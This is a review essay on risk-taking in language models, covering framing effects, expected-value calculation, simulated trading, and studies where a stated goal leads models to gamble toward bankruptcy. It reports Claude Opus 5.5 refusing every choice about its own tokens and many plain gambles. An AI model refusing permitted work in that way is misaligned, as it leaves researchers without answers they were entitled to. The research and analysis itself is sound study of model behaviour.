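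Prospect theory's value function explains this result less well. Suppose the opponent will otherwise score two more points and the reference point is a level score. The certain option then leaves the team 16.5 points behind, while the riskiest leaves it 15 behind with a 25% chance and 17 behind otherwise. The 1992 formula gives both options a value of about −26.5, with the gamble ahead by only 0.004. The curve is almost straight this far from the reference point, so someone who followed it would be close to indifferent. The formula favours the gamble more clearly if the reference point is the present deficit, but then the goal of winning plays no part in the explanation. Target attainment, with a generous reading of the story, fits both versions better.

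### The version without a story

Payne also gave GPT-4o and o3 the same choice in mathematical notation, with no story, and the framing effect vanished. The loss version started below the reference point and the gain version started at it. When Payne allowed the models to declare the options equal, o3 did so in all 200 runs and GPT-4o in 196 of 200. When Payne required them to pick one, both models took the certain half point in every valid run of either version.

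Payne reads this as strong evidence that the bias is in the language, since the same models reasoned correctly once the language was gone. But the mathematical prompt did more than remove the story. With Δ as the change from the starting position, it specified the value function

V(Δ) = Δ

and asked for the action with the highest expected V. This is a straight line with a lambda of 1 and no diminishing sensitivity, so declaring the options equal was the correct answer. A person who followed the same instructions would also show no framing effect. A fairer test would have listed the three gambles in plain numbers and asked the model which it preferred. The required choices are a little more informative, because the formula does not say how to break a tie, and both models broke it in favour of certainty.

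### Lives saved and lives lost

*Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* (Chandramouli and Gernand, 2026) came closer to changing only the wording. In each of its four scenarios, 600 units are at risk: people in a disease outbreak, thousands of dollars in a reserve fund, pieces of equipment in a storm, or hectares of forest in a wildfire. The safe option saves 200 units for certain, and the risky one saves either all 600 or none. In the outbreak and the storm, the chance of saving all 600 is one in three, so both options have an expected value of 200. In the other two scenarios, that chance is between 10% and 50%.

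The safe option in the outbreak problem is described as 200 people saved for certain in the gain wording and as 400 certain deaths in the loss wording. Prospect theory predicts that people will choose the safe option in the gain wording and the gamble in the loss wording. With nobody saved as the reference point, the 1992 formula gives the safe option a value of 106 and the gamble 93. With nobody lost as the reference point, the values are −439 for the safe option and −418 for the gamble.

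The researchers collected 11,519 choices from six models. All of them answered without reasoning first, and the position of the safe option varied at random. In some runs, a model could first open two, three or four of seven information cards on matters such as cost, timing and the worst case. The table shows how often each model chose the safe option without cards, and the percentage-point gap between gain and loss wording.

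| Model | Safe, gain wording | Safe, loss wording | Gap, no cards | Gap, two cards | Gap, four cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84% | 5% | 79 | 44 | 32 |
| Qwen3 235B | 98% | 28% | 69 | 2 | 10 |
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 38% | 62 | 11 | 4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 83% | 23% | 60 | 36 | 66 |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 59% | 41 | 15 | 6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97% | 70% | 27 | 17 | 7 |

Without cards, every model gambled much more under loss wording, with gaps of 27 to 79 points. Differences between topics cannot explain this, because each topic appeared in both wordings. This is the clearest evidence here that models from several developers can show the framing effect in the same direction as humans when they answer directly.

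The size of the effect was much less stable than its direction. Paraphrases that kept the numbers and the gain or loss wording changed the gap by 7 to 50 points, depending on the model. Two cards reduced the gap in all six models, but in Qwen3 and GPT-4o-mini the gap grew again with four. Chandramouli and Gernand had decided to treat a gap as negligible only if its whole confidence interval lay within 10 points of zero. Only two of the 18 combinations of model and card limit met this standard: GPT-4.1 with four cards and Qwen3 with two.

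The researchers give several reasons why the smaller gap between wordings with cards may not mean that more information makes models less sensitive to wording. Most of the added details counted against the gamble, so the cards may have pushed models towards the safe option under either wording. With gain wording, models with cards already chose the safe option at least 96% of the time, which left almost no room for such a push to show, so the gap would shrink anyway. The cards also described outcomes both as kept and as lost, whichever wording the scenario used. Finally, the prompt format differed, because models with cards first chose which to open, while models without cards answered in a single step.

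For GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, most of the gap that remained with cards came from the sentence saying 400 people would die. In those runs, they chose the safe option 73% and 66% of the time, compared with at least 96.7% in every other scenario. Without the outbreak scenario, their gaps were at most 1 and 3 points. The outbreak closely resembles the "Asian disease" problem that Tversky and Kahneman published in 1981, so the models may have recognised it, or they may have reacted to the mention of deaths. Familiarity could matter a good deal. In *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026), loss wording raised the probability a model called Jev assigned to a gamble by 34 points on the original task but lowered it by 11 on an edited version.

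Chandramouli and Gernand also gave the four original scenarios to 198 students. When students opened no more than one card, they chose the safe option 69% of the time in the gain scenarios and 49% in the loss scenarios. This gap of 19 points is smaller than any of the models' gaps without cards, but the comparison is not fair because the students always saw the gain scenarios first, saw each topic in only one wording, and decided for themselves how many cards to open. The study therefore supports the claim that the effect runs in the same direction in models and people, but it cannot show whether models have copied the strength of the human effect.

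### Winners and losers in simulated markets

In a market, a trader's purchase price can act as the reference point, without a researcher having to set one through wording. Investors tend to sell shares that have risen since they bought them and keep shares that have fallen, which economists call the disposition effect. In prospect theory's terms, they take a sure profit when they are ahead and gamble on a recovery when they are behind.

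Ouyang and Sui (2026), in *Dissecting AI Trading*, looked for this effect in simulated markets with fourteen models. Most of their models traded against copies of themselves and against other models. Each agent started with 100 units of cash and four shares. In each of the 20 periods, cash earned 5% interest and each share paid a dividend of 0.4 or 1.0 with equal probability. Each share also paid 14 at the end. Since the average dividend was 0.7, a share was worth 0.7 / 0.05 = 14 throughout, and anyone who knew this should have ignored its purchase price.

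Ouyang and Sui's agents were more likely to be net sellers when the market price was above their average purchase price. The increase was only 5.0 percentage points, though Ouyang and Sui call it pronounced. It fell to 3.9 points after they allowed for differences between periods and simulations, and to between 1.6 and 3.3 when they also accounted for the agents' own price forecasts. They suggest that the models internalised the habit from human writing about markets, but leave open whether the models are doing more than reproducing patterns in the training text.

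Some of this selling may also have been sensible. The agents had not paid for their first four shares, so Ouyang and Sui set the purchase price of those shares at 14. For an agent that had bought nothing since, a "gain" meant that the price was above the true value, which is when it should sell. The forecasts do not fully correct for this, because an agent can expect the price to stay high for several periods and still know that each share will pay only 14 at the end. An experiment that gave agents different purchase prices at the same market price would distinguish between the two explanations.

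Yee and Koh found almost no disposition effect in four models. The models scored 0.06 on their measure, compared with a human benchmark of 1.60, and the most effective investor profile they tried raised this only to 0.21. Loss aversion in simple gambles was also weak, with a lambda of 1.12, although a loss-averse profile raised it to 3.00. But the starting prompt described an analytical investor who goes by expected values. The low scores therefore show that models can follow that description, but they are weaker evidence of what models would do without it.

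*LLM Trading* (Henning, Ojha and colleagues, 2025) found that models did not trade like people. The study used almost the same market, with 30 periods instead of 20, and compared six models with 19 markets of human traders. People produced a large bubble, with the average price typically about 21 units from the true value of 14. When all the traders were copies of one model, the typical gap ranged from 0.7 units for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to about 5 for GPT-3.5. Prices in the Grok-2 market rose and crashed in a pattern similar to the human one, but on a much smaller scale.

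These results count against the idea that models copy human behaviour wholesale. They are weaker evidence about attitudes to loss, because Henning and colleagues measured prices and forecasts, not whether agents held on to losing shares. A disposition effect could help keep the price near 14, since agents would sell as it rose. Bubbles also depend on how traders react to one another, and twenty copies of the same model may disagree less than twenty people.

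The two market studies also got different results for the same models. GPT-4o's typical pricing error was 0.9 units in Henning and colleagues' markets and 5.3 in Ouyang and Sui's, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's errors were 0.7 and 4.3. Ouyang and Sui's agents had larger errors even though they were told to be rational and that a share was worth exactly 14. If models have inherited a human way of trading, how much they show it depends heavily on details of the market and the prompt.

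### From wording to goals

None of these studies gave a model an explicit target that the safe option could not reach, so applying their results to goals assumes that a goal sets the same reference point as loss wording. In the outbreak scenario, the loss wording sets the reference point at 600 people saved, as would a goal of saving all 600. If a model gambles under loss wording because it has learned a human-like value function, it should also gamble when given that goal.

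But a model could learn to react to the word "die" without learning about distance from a reference point. Even in people, wording and goals have different effects, since the framing effect disappeared when Marbacher and colleagues gave participants a goal.

The evidence from trading is also indirect because the experiments tested only the effect of the purchase price, which the trader has already paid, and not the effect of a goal still to be reached. Suppose an agent bought a share at 20, has a target of 30 and sees a price of 25. The share is above its purchase price, so the disposition effect would lead the agent to sell, but the agent is still short of its target, which would favour holding on.

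## The case that newer models calculate expected value instead

Suppose a model can choose between a sure number of tokens and a gamble with a 50% chance of 20 tokens and a 50% chance of nothing. If it multiplies payoffs by probabilities, it will value the gamble the same as 10 sure tokens, which economists call the gamble's certainty equivalent. A goal of 20 tokens would not change the certainty equivalent, because it doesn't change either option's average payoff.

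With a curved value function, the goal changes the certainty equivalent. Under the 1992 formula, it is 9.1 tokens with no goal and 10.9 with a goal of 20. An agent that cares only about reaching the goal would refuse any sure amount below 20.

Some researchers think that newer models choose between gambles by calculating expected value. If so, a goal can't change their choices by shifting their reference point, because they don't use one, even though they may have read a great deal about how people feel when they fall short. Most of the evidence for this view comes from gambles with no goal in the prompt, so it bears more on whether models calculate than on whether they would still consider only points when given a target.

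### Reasoning and conversational models

In *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik gave 20 models and 360 people in the United States the same choices and compared their answers with those of an imaginary agent that always takes the option with the higher expected value. The answers of the leading reasoning models, GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, had correlations of 0.86 to 1 with the agent's, where 1 is a perfect match. The correlation was below 0.5 for the conversational models GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-Chat, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5.

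None of these models chose much like people. The highest correlation with the human answers was 0.42, for Claude Haiku 4.5. The conversational models calculate less, but they are not simply more human, because wording a choice as a gain or a loss affected them more than it affected people.

All of this rests on three pairs of options, which the researchers presented both as gains and as losses:

| First option | Second option | Expected values |
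|---|---|---|
| 33% chance of 100 | 34% chance of 96 | 33 and 32.64 |
| 80% chance of 5,000 | 3,500 for certain | 4,000 and 3,500 |
| 10% chance of 7 | 20% chance of 4 | 0.70 and 0.80 |

Ge and colleagues turned these pairs into 36 questions per model by varying the order, the gain or loss wording and the explanation they asked for. The first pair is good evidence of calculation because the averages differ by only about 1%, and a rough impression would not reliably pick the higher one. But the researchers chose pairs where people are known to depart from expected value, which probably explains why human choices correlated only 0.14 with the calculating agent's. Only one of the pairs includes a sure amount, the usual safe option in a goal experiment.

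The three pairs also cannot show whether a model values payoffs along a straight line or a curve. When Ge and colleagues fitted a version of prospect theory to the answers, the exponent was 0.87 for GPT-5.1, the same as for people, and 1.33 for the reasoning model Olmo-3-7B-Think, which bends the curve the other way. Both fits were almost perfect, because both curves favor the option with the higher average payoff in all three pairs. In these fits, GPT-5.1 differed from people mainly in how consistently it chose. The shape of the line matters for goals because a new reference point can change a model's choices only if the model values payoffs along a curve.

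The study provides better evidence about the effect of training. Three of the open models, Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3-30B and Olmo-3-7B, come in a conversational version and a version trained for mathematical reasoning. All three reasoning versions behaved much more like the expected-value agent than their conversational counterparts did, and Ge and colleagues conclude that mathematical training accounts for most of the difference. Olmo complicates this a little because its developers started the conversational version from an early checkpoint of the reasoning version, so it had already received some of the same training. Its later training seems to have weakened its tendency to follow expected value.

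Reasoning models can also calculate more before they answer. When Ge and colleagues asked the conversational models for a brief mathematical explanation, the models often followed expected value less closely than when asked for a single sentence. However, the prompt asked for a letter plus an explanation, so a model could give its letter first and then defend it.

The researchers also replaced the stated probabilities with a list of 20 or 100 past payoffs, which added 288 questions. The leading reasoning models moved only moderately away from expected value, but the conversational models and most of the smaller reasoning models moved much further. A sales manager with a quota usually has past results rather than stated odds, so results from gambles with stated odds may overstate how closely a model would follow expected value at work.

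### The drift towards risk neutrality

Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) at Rethink Priorities measured certainty equivalents directly in *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors*. They had models choose between a 50% chance of 20 tokens and a guaranteed amount, testing every whole number from 5 to 15 and repeating each choice 50 times. They then fitted a curve to the answers to find the certainty equivalent, the guaranteed amount a model would choose half the time.

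The certainty equivalent rose from 7.57 tokens for GPT-4.1 to 9.29 for GPT-5.1 and 9.49 for GPT-5.6. GPT-5.6's figure is about what this test would give a risk-neutral model that takes the sure amount when it equals the gamble's average payoff. Such a model would gamble when the sure amount is 9 tokens and take the sure amount when it is 10, so the estimate would fall halfway between them.

But whole-token steps are too coarse to distinguish expected value from the 1992 value function. Someone who followed that function would have a certainty equivalent of 9.1, so they would also gamble against 9, accept 10 and score about 9.5. Tversky and Kahneman's full theory predicts more caution, because they estimated that people treat a 50% chance of a gain more like 42%. That lowers the certainty equivalent to about 7.5, close to GPT-4.1's result. So the newer GPT models lack most of the caution that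 the full theory predicts, but the test cannot rule out the slight curve in the value function that would make them respond to a goal.

The models' written explanations are better evidence that they calculate. Mikaelson and colleagues compared an older and a newer model from each of seven families. They used two other models to classify 13,538 replies that chose the option with the lower expected value and a sample of replies that chose the higher one. In six families, the newer model chose the lower expected value less often. Among replies that chose the higher expected value, the share whose explanation ignored the story rose in all seven families, with the largest increase from 35% for GPT-4o to 93% for GPT-5.6.

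The older models could already do the arithmetic. Most of them stated an expected value in at least 93% of the replies that went against it, and they rarely got it wrong. They calculated the average but then based their choice on the story, much as o3 did in Payne's military scenarios. Newer models give the calculation more weight. This makes the view less secure, because a model that has learned to ignore drought or traffic when choosing between numbers may not have learned to ignore its instructions. The models' written reasons may also differ from what produced their choices, as Mikaelson and colleagues acknowledge.

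### Which current models are risk neutral?

The drift toward expected value is clearest in the GPT models, but several other recent models remain cautious even in gambles without a story. The table gives certainty equivalents for a 50% chance of $400 and for the 20-token gamble. A model that calculated expected value perfectly and took the sure option in a tie would score about $190 and 9.5 tokens.

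| Model | 50% chance of $400 | 20 tokens, for itself | 20 tokens, for a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $190 | 9.50 | 9.50 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | $190 | 9.50 | 9.10 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | $185 | 9.64 | 9.46 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | $172 | 9.50 | 9.48 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $165 | 9.10 | 7.98 |
| Kimi K3 | $137 | 9.60 | 7.76 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | $123 | 10.44 | 9.58 |
| GLM-5.2 | $65 | 9.50 | 8.34 |

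GLM-5.2 would give up a gamble worth $200 on average for about $65. GLM-5.2 and Llama 4 Maverick are each more cautious than their predecessors in these plain gambles. A ninth model, Qwen3-8B, did not answer consistently enough for a dollar estimate.

For the last column, the prompts asked the model to choose for a human by estimating what that person would prefer. Five models became reliably more cautious, which suggests that they adjusted to what they thought a person would want. A goal in the prompt states more directly what someone wants, so these models may well respond to it. GPT-5.6 gave the same answer whoever received the tokens.

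However, GPT-5.6 became slightly risk averse at high stakes. In another test, the gamble paid either 0.5 or 1.5 times its expected value, which Mikaelson and colleagues raised from $10 to $10 million. GPT-5.6 was risk neutral at $10, but at $10 million it would accept about 8% less than the expected value to avoid the gamble. The discount grew from about 5% to 15% for Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5, and from 10% to 24% for Claude Sonnet 5.

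The value function does not explain this growing caution. With the 1992 exponent, it would give a discount of about 1.6% at every scale, because multiplying all payoffs by the same number leaves the percentage unchanged. The models also didn't lack the gamble's expected value, since it was in the prompt. Mikaelson and colleagues suggest that the models may have copied people's greater caution with large sums, or that safety training may have made them more careful when more is at stake.

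Llama 4 Maverick stayed within 4% of neutral throughout that test, even though it was very cautious about the $400 gamble in the table. The stakes test used narrower gambles, and its prompt stated the expected value, which may have encouraged the model to use it.

### When a larger number is not better

Claude Opus 5 was strongly risk averse in six of thirteen realistic scenarios, including one about its own autonomy. In one version, it could make 14 of every 100 decisions without human review, or take an even chance of 80 or 10. The gamble averages 45, which Opus calculated correctly before choosing the 14. It explained that oversight catches its mistakes, so it did not see independence as something to maximise. Calling the model risk averse is misleading here, since an agent that doesn't want more of something has no reason to gamble for it.

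Its successor, Claude Opus 5.5, often refused to answer. It refused every choice about its own tokens and up to a third of the calls in some gambles with no story. In the autonomy scenario, it refused 89% of the time when the gamble came first and 1% when the sure option did. A refusal is not a choice of the safe option, though Mikaelson and colleagues describe these refusals as extreme risk aversion. They left Opus 5.5 out of their main analysis, and its refusals provide little evidence about whether it calculates expected value.

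Investment was the only subject on which even the models closest to risk-neutral became cautious. The scenario put the model in charge of a teachers' pension fund and offered a choice between a fixed return and an even chance of 12% or 2% a year. The gamble averages 7%, yet GPT-5.6, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Opus 5 often took a lower fixed return, usually because a decade at 2% would leave the fund short of what it owed.

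The same worry could also lead to the opposite choice. In one reply, Gemini chose the gamble over a fixed 5%, reasoning that pension plans typically assume returns of 6.5% to 7.5%, so a safe 5% would almost guarantee a shortfall. Gemini had supplied this target itself from general knowledge. The choice is consistent with goal-induced risk taking, since the value function favours the gamble at −2.6 against −4.1 when the reference point is 7%. But the gamble also had the higher average, so we can't tell from the reply which rule the model followed.

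The expected value in this scenario depends on whether the model averages annual rates or final amounts. The gamble and the fixed return both average 7% a year, but the gamble has a higher average final amount. After ten years, it leaves an average of 2.16 times the starting value, compared with 1.97 times for the fixed return. Some models compared final amounts. Judging which option better meets the fund's obligations would require a third calculation.

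### Maximising instructions and thresholds

Two of the benchmark's results involve prompt wording that resembles a goal. In some realistic scenarios, such as advice on which crop to plant, models were risk averse but unstable. Mikaelson and colleagues report that most of the instability came from adding "your goal is to maximize X". In three scenarios built to test this kind of instability, small prompt changes shifted the certainty equivalent by 0.15 to 0.24 of the range of payoffs. The researchers suggest that the original prompts didn't specify whether the model should maximise the number or show restraint, and that the model resolved this ambiguity separately in each reply.

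In the plain token gamble, the leading models barely reacted to rewording. Two of the variants told the model to maximise its tokens, and the results for GPT-5.6, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.6 changed by less than a hundredth of a token. This figure excludes the 20% of variants with the most variable results, which may include those two, so it is not a direct test of the instruction to maximise. A model that already maximises expected tokens would also have no reason to change its choices when asked for as many as possible, and the request sets no target that the safe option could fall short of.

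The other result comes from scenarios with a stated threshold, where a low outcome has a specific consequence, such as a bridge closing or regulators seizing a bank. Models departed from expected value just as much in these scenarios, but rewording the prompt shifted their certainty equivalents by only 0.01 to 0.06 of the range. Mikaelson and colleagues tentatively suggest that some models treat the threshold as a line they must not cross and apply that rule however the prompt is phrased.

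Such a rule could produce caution or risk taking, depending on whether the safe option meets the threshold. Suppose a bank must hold at least 100 in reserve. If it can keep 120 for certain or take an even chance of 90 or 170, the rule favours the certain 120, although the gamble averages 130. If the certain amount is 90 and the gamble offers an even chance of 60 or 110, the rule favours the gamble, although it averages only 85. Models were cautious in the benchmark's threshold cases, which shows that a stated limit can outweigh the average. An assigned goal above the safe option might also outweigh the average, but lead models to take more risk.

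### Feelings that do not carry over into choices

A model could choose by expected value and still describe gains and losses asymmetrically. In *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, Marks and Vollberg (2026) asked models to rate, from −50 to 50, how they would feel about winning or losing between £0.20 and £12. The models then chose between gambles and sure amounts in the same range. The study covered nine models tuned for dialogue or instructions and one with only pretraining.

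When the nine tuned models rated one outcome at a time, their ratings flattened quickly as the amounts grew. The fitted exponents were between 0.01 and 0.37, so doubling an amount raised its rating by at most 29%. Eight of the nine rated gains more intensely than equal losses, the reverse of loss aversion. Gemini 3 Flash rated wins of £6 to £12 at the top of the scale, but losses of the same size only about halfway down. The pretrained model also rated gains more intensely, so later training is unlikely to be the only cause. Marks and Vollberg point out that people use positive emotion words more often than negative ones, and a model could learn that imbalance from text.

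Most of this pattern disappeared when the models made choices. Five of the models took the gamble at least 94% of the time when it had the higher expected value and at most 10% of the time when it had the lower one. Estimates of lambda for the nine tuned models ranged from 0.88 to 1.59. When the expected values were equal, most models took the sure amount. Prospect theory still fitted the choices of eight models best, partly because it could account for this preference for certainty.

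Ratings and choices may differ because choosing involves comparing outcomes. When GPT-5 nano and Kimi K2.5 rated all the outcomes together in one prompt, the exponents rose to between 0.87 and 0.98, meaning the ratings were nearly proportional to the amounts of money. A choice always presents at least two outcomes together, so it may encourage the same proportional treatment. Marks and Vollberg also found that each model's own ratings did not reliably predict its choices better than the amounts of money did.

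These results support the view that models calculate expected value, at least for small bets. They also mean that asking a model how it would feel about missing a goal is a poor way to predict whether it would gamble to reach it. But they do not show that models have no reference point. With a lambda of 1, the value curve can still bend, and that bend is what makes gambling below a goal attractive. And if a model's valuation changes with the rest of the prompt, the model could also compare outcomes with a target stated there.

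### Twelve models that avoid risk

Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, reached a different conclusion about risk. They asked twelve models to choose between investment portfolios and found that every one was risk averse. Each prompt gave the expected return and the standard deviation, a measure of how widely returns vary, and required a one-letter answer. With μ as the expected return and σ as the standard deviation, both in percent, Buchanan and Foster estimated the value V of a portfolio as:

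V = μ − β(σ² + μ²)

A β of zero means that only the expected return affects the model's choice, and a larger β means greater risk aversion. The estimates ranged from 0.0031 for Qwen3 8B to 0.0114 for Ministral 3 8B. Suppose a model can keep a portfolio with an expected return of 10% and a standard deviation of 30%, or switch to one with a standard deviation of 35%. A risk-neutral model would switch if the new portfolio's expected return were above 10%. By these estimates, Qwen3 8B would switch only above about 11.1%, and Ministral only above about 15.2%.

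None of the twelve models reasoned before answering, so the results do not contradict the finding that reasoning models follow expected value. But a lack of time to calculate cannot fully explain the results, because the prompt stated each expected return. A model only had to pick the larger number to maximize expected return, and it still accepted a lower return for less risk. The subject probably matters too, since finance texts teach investors to balance risk against return, and the pension scenario made even GPT-5.6 cautious.

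Buchanan and Foster also tested whether irrelevant changes affected the models' choices. When both options were the same portfolio, an unbiased model should have chosen each letter half the time, for a score of 1. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemma 4 31B scored 0.000, which means they almost always gave the same letter, and the best score was 0.836. Another test added a third portfolio that was worse than both others. This should not have changed the relative odds of the original two, but it did in every model, with scores from 0.122 to 0.920.

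The models still always favoured a portfolio with a higher return and lower risk, and their rankings were rarely circular. The order of their preferences was therefore fairly stable, but the strength varied. In an experiment on goals, a small change in choices between nearly equal options could come from adding any sentence or number to the prompt, so a control prompt that uses the number in a neutral role becomes more important.

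Buchanan and Foster fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B towards two values of β, 0.0001, which is almost risk neutral, and 0.0045. The model's estimated β was 0.009 before fine-tuning, and its choices closely matched both targets afterwards. Risk neutrality can therefore result from training, and a developer could choose or reverse it. It need not follow from a model becoming more capable, and the caution of Opus 5 also counts against the idea that it does.

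### Expected value of what?

Critics of this view can accept that newer models are risk neutral in plain lotteries and still expect them to gamble for a goal. In a lottery over tokens, there is little doubt that the quantity to average is the number of tokens. A prompt that names a target may make success or failure matter instead. A model that calculated expected value perfectly would then take the earlier 10% chance of 100 over a certain 95.

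*Sparks of Rationality* (2026) uses four axioms of expected utility theory to test whether language models are rational. Together, the axioms imply that an agent chooses as if it were maximising the average of some utility function, but they don't specify the function's shape. Utility could rise in a straight line with the number of tokens or jump at a target, so a model could pass every such test and still take more risk when given a goal.

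The argument for calculation is that the most neutral models seem to ignore almost everything except the numbers. GPT-5.6 gave the same answers whether the tokens were for itself, a person or another AI, and whether or not they determined how much computing power the recipient would get. If it treats a goal as just another detail, it should ignore that too. But none of those details made 19 tokens count as a failure, and the threshold scenarios suggest that models can be quite rigid once a prompt sets a condition like that.

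Researchers could resolve much of this by adding a goal of 20 tokens to the token gamble and offering sure amounts in steps smaller than one token. A model that still averaged tokens would keep its certainty equivalent at 10, while the certainty equivalent of a model that followed the 1992 curve would rise from 9.1 to 10.9. A model that refused even 19 sure tokens would be choosing by its chance of reaching 20, and its arithmetic could still be correct.

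## The case that goals in the prompt produce the risk taking

A model that correctly compares average payoffs in plain lotteries may still take a losing bet if the prompt gives it a goal. Some researchers think such goals cause most of the risk taking they see. On this view, a model has no standing tendency to take risks when it is below a goal, because without a goal in the prompt it has nothing to fall short of.

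If goals in the prompt produce the risk taking, adding one sentence that states a goal should make a cautious model take more risk, even when its balance, the odds and the payoffs stay the same. Most of the evidence comes from a study of simulated gambling.

### Two games that lose money

In *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?*, Lee, Shin and colleagues (2025) gave language models $100 to play a slot machine. Each bet had a 30% chance of paying three times the stake and otherwise paid nothing, so a $10 bet returned $9 on average. Before every round, the model could either bet or stop and keep its balance. Stopping before the first bet gave the highest expected balance.

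The revised version of the study, for the NeurIPS conference in 2026, covers four commercial models (GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.5 Haiku) and two small open ones (LLaMA-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B). Each model played 3,200 games. In half of the games every bet was $10, and in the other half the model chose how much to bet. Lee and colleagues also tested all 32 combinations of five optional sentences in the prompt. They used one sentence to ask the model to set its own target amount and base its decisions on it, and another to tell it to maximise its reward. A third hinted at a hidden pattern, and the last two gave the size of the payout and the chance of winning.

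In a second task, the model could leave with its money or invest some of it in one of three gambles. For LLaMA and Gemma, the gambles were a 50% chance of getting back 1.8 times the investment, a 25% chance of 3.6 times and a 10% chance of 9 times. All three lose 10% on average, so they differ only in how widely the results vary. Lee and colleagues used four prompts, which contained the target sentence, the maximising sentence, both or neither, and set the largest investment at $10, $30, $50 or $70. Each model played 800 games with the target sentence and 800 without it.

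| Model | Bankrupt, no target | Bankrupt, target | Riskiest gamble, no target | Riskiest gamble, target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 16.1% | 49.5% | 44.6% | 64.2% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 5.9% | 33.2% | 35.8% | 51.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 51.4% | 67.6% | 88.1% | 93.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 21.4% | 42.4% | 1.6% | 4.8% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 7.0% | 10.8% | 20.5% | 28.3% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 10.6% | 10.9% | 0.9% | 0.4% |

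On average, the models went bankrupt in about 36% of investment games with the target sentence and 19% without it. They chose the riskiest gamble in 38% to 42% of decisions under the two prompts with the sentence and 26% to 32% under the two without it. Bankruptcy rose by 16 to 33 percentage points in the four commercial models, but by only about 4 in LLaMA and hardly at all in Gemma.

The figures for the riskiest gamble are less reliable than those for bankruptcy. Many replies from the two GPT models hit a length limit before reaching a decision, and the scoring program then recorded the last option they had mentioned. In the replies that included a decision, the GPT models chose the riskiest gamble about 5% of the time without a target and 20% to 26% of the time with one. The target still raised the rate, but these rates are far below those in the table. Lee and colleagues also describe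 the equal 10% losses as the design for LLaMA and Gemma only, so when the commercial models move to the riskiest gamble, it is weaker evidence that they prefer variance.

The maximising sentence is a useful comparison because, like "do your best" in the experiments of Larrick, Heath and Wu, it encourages a good result without specifying a number. Claude and Gemini, whose replies were complete, went bankrupt in 34% of investment games with neither sentence, 39% with the maximising sentence, 53% with the target sentence and 57% with both. The target sentence therefore had a much larger effect than the maximising sentence. In the slot machine, the two sentences had about the same effect, at least on LLaMA and Gemma. Each raised the share of the balance these models bet by about five percentage points. An instruction to maximise should have made them stop, since every bet loses money on average,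 but they may have read it as a request to play.

The models also gambled more when prompts were longer. When they chose their own bets in the slot machine, the bankruptcy rate across four of the models rose from 11.5% with none of the five sentences to 59% with all of them. The target and maximising sentences contributed more to this rise than the hint about patterns or the statement of the odds, so length alone does not explain the effect of a target.

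### The best way to double $100

Lee and colleagues interpret the results as signs of something like gambling addiction, which grows when models have more freedom to choose their targets and bets. But a model that was only pursuing its target would also gamble. If the target is $200 and the balance is $100, the model can't reach the target without betting, and some ways of betting are much more likely to get it there than others.

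Suppose it bets $10 at a time on the slot machine until it has at least $200 or nothing. A win adds $20 and a loss takes away $10. To find its chance of success, we need a number r other than 1 for which

0.3r² + 0.7/r = 1

The positive solution is about 1.107. With B as the balance in units of $10, a win multiplies r^B by r² and a loss divides it by r, so the equation means that the average of r^B stays the same from one bet to the next. It starts at r^10, or 2.77. If the model goes bankrupt it ends at 1, and if the model succeeds it ends at 7.68 or 8.50, depending on whether the last win takes the balance to $200 or $210. The average over successful games is about 7.94, so the chance of success q is:

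q = (2.77 − 1) / (7.94 − 1) = 0.255

The model would therefore double its money about a quarter of the time.

Now suppose it bets just enough to reach $200 with one win, or everything it has if that isn't enough. The first bet is $50, which succeeds 30% of the time. After a loss it bets the remaining $50 and has a 30% chance of reaching $150. From $150 it needs a bet of only $25, and if it loses, it can try again with $37.50 and then $56.25. Its overall chance from $150 is about 70%. Starting from $100, its chance of success is:

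0.30 + 0.70 × 0.30 × 0.70 = 0.447

Large bets raise the chance of doubling the money from about 25% to about 45% because the model stakes less in total. The machine keeps a tenth of every dollar bet. A player who bets $10 at a time stakes about $480 on average before the game ends, compared with about $106 for one who makes the large bets. No betting plan can succeed half the time, since even a fair game would only allow 50%.

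The 2025 version of the study counts these large bets as irrational. Its irrationality index is a weighted sum of the average share of the balance that the player bets (0.4), how often the player raises the bet after a loss (0.3), and how often a bet is at least half the balance (0.3). A player who bets $50, loses, bets the other $50 and loses again scores 0.6, although both bets were part of the plan that was more likely to reach $200. When the models chose their own bets, Gemini had the highest average score, 0.265.

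The bankruptcy rate has the same problem. A player who won't stop before reaching $200 will go bankrupt in more than half of games, however well it bets. If the target is $150, it will go bankrupt in at least a third. The models' average of 36% could therefore mean that they bet sensibly toward modest targets, bet badly toward very modest ones, or sometimes gave up on their targets.

### Do the models play for the target?

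The models' stopping decisions fit target attainment, the rule of choosing the option most likely to reach the goal. In a small comparison using the slot machine, Gemma stopped in 64% of decisions when the prompt had no target sentence and in 6% when it had one. With the sentence added, its average bet rose from 5% of its balance to 22%. The odds were the same under both prompts, so the sentence seems to have removed much of Gemma's reason to stop.

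The size and choice of bets fit this explanation less well. If a model in the investment task can stake $10 a round and wants to turn $100 into $200, the 10% gamble gives it about a 37% chance of success, and the 50% gamble only about 7%. With the 50% gamble, small losses would usually use up the money before small wins could double it. A model that cared only about doubling its money should have moved to the 10% gamble, the riskiest one, but Claude rarely chose it, even though Claude's bankruptcy rate doubled. In the slot machine, when Claude could choose its bets, it played an average of 28 rounds and staked a total of $483, close to what someone trying to double the money with $10 bets would stake. This does not look like an efficient way to reach a target, although the average includes games without one.

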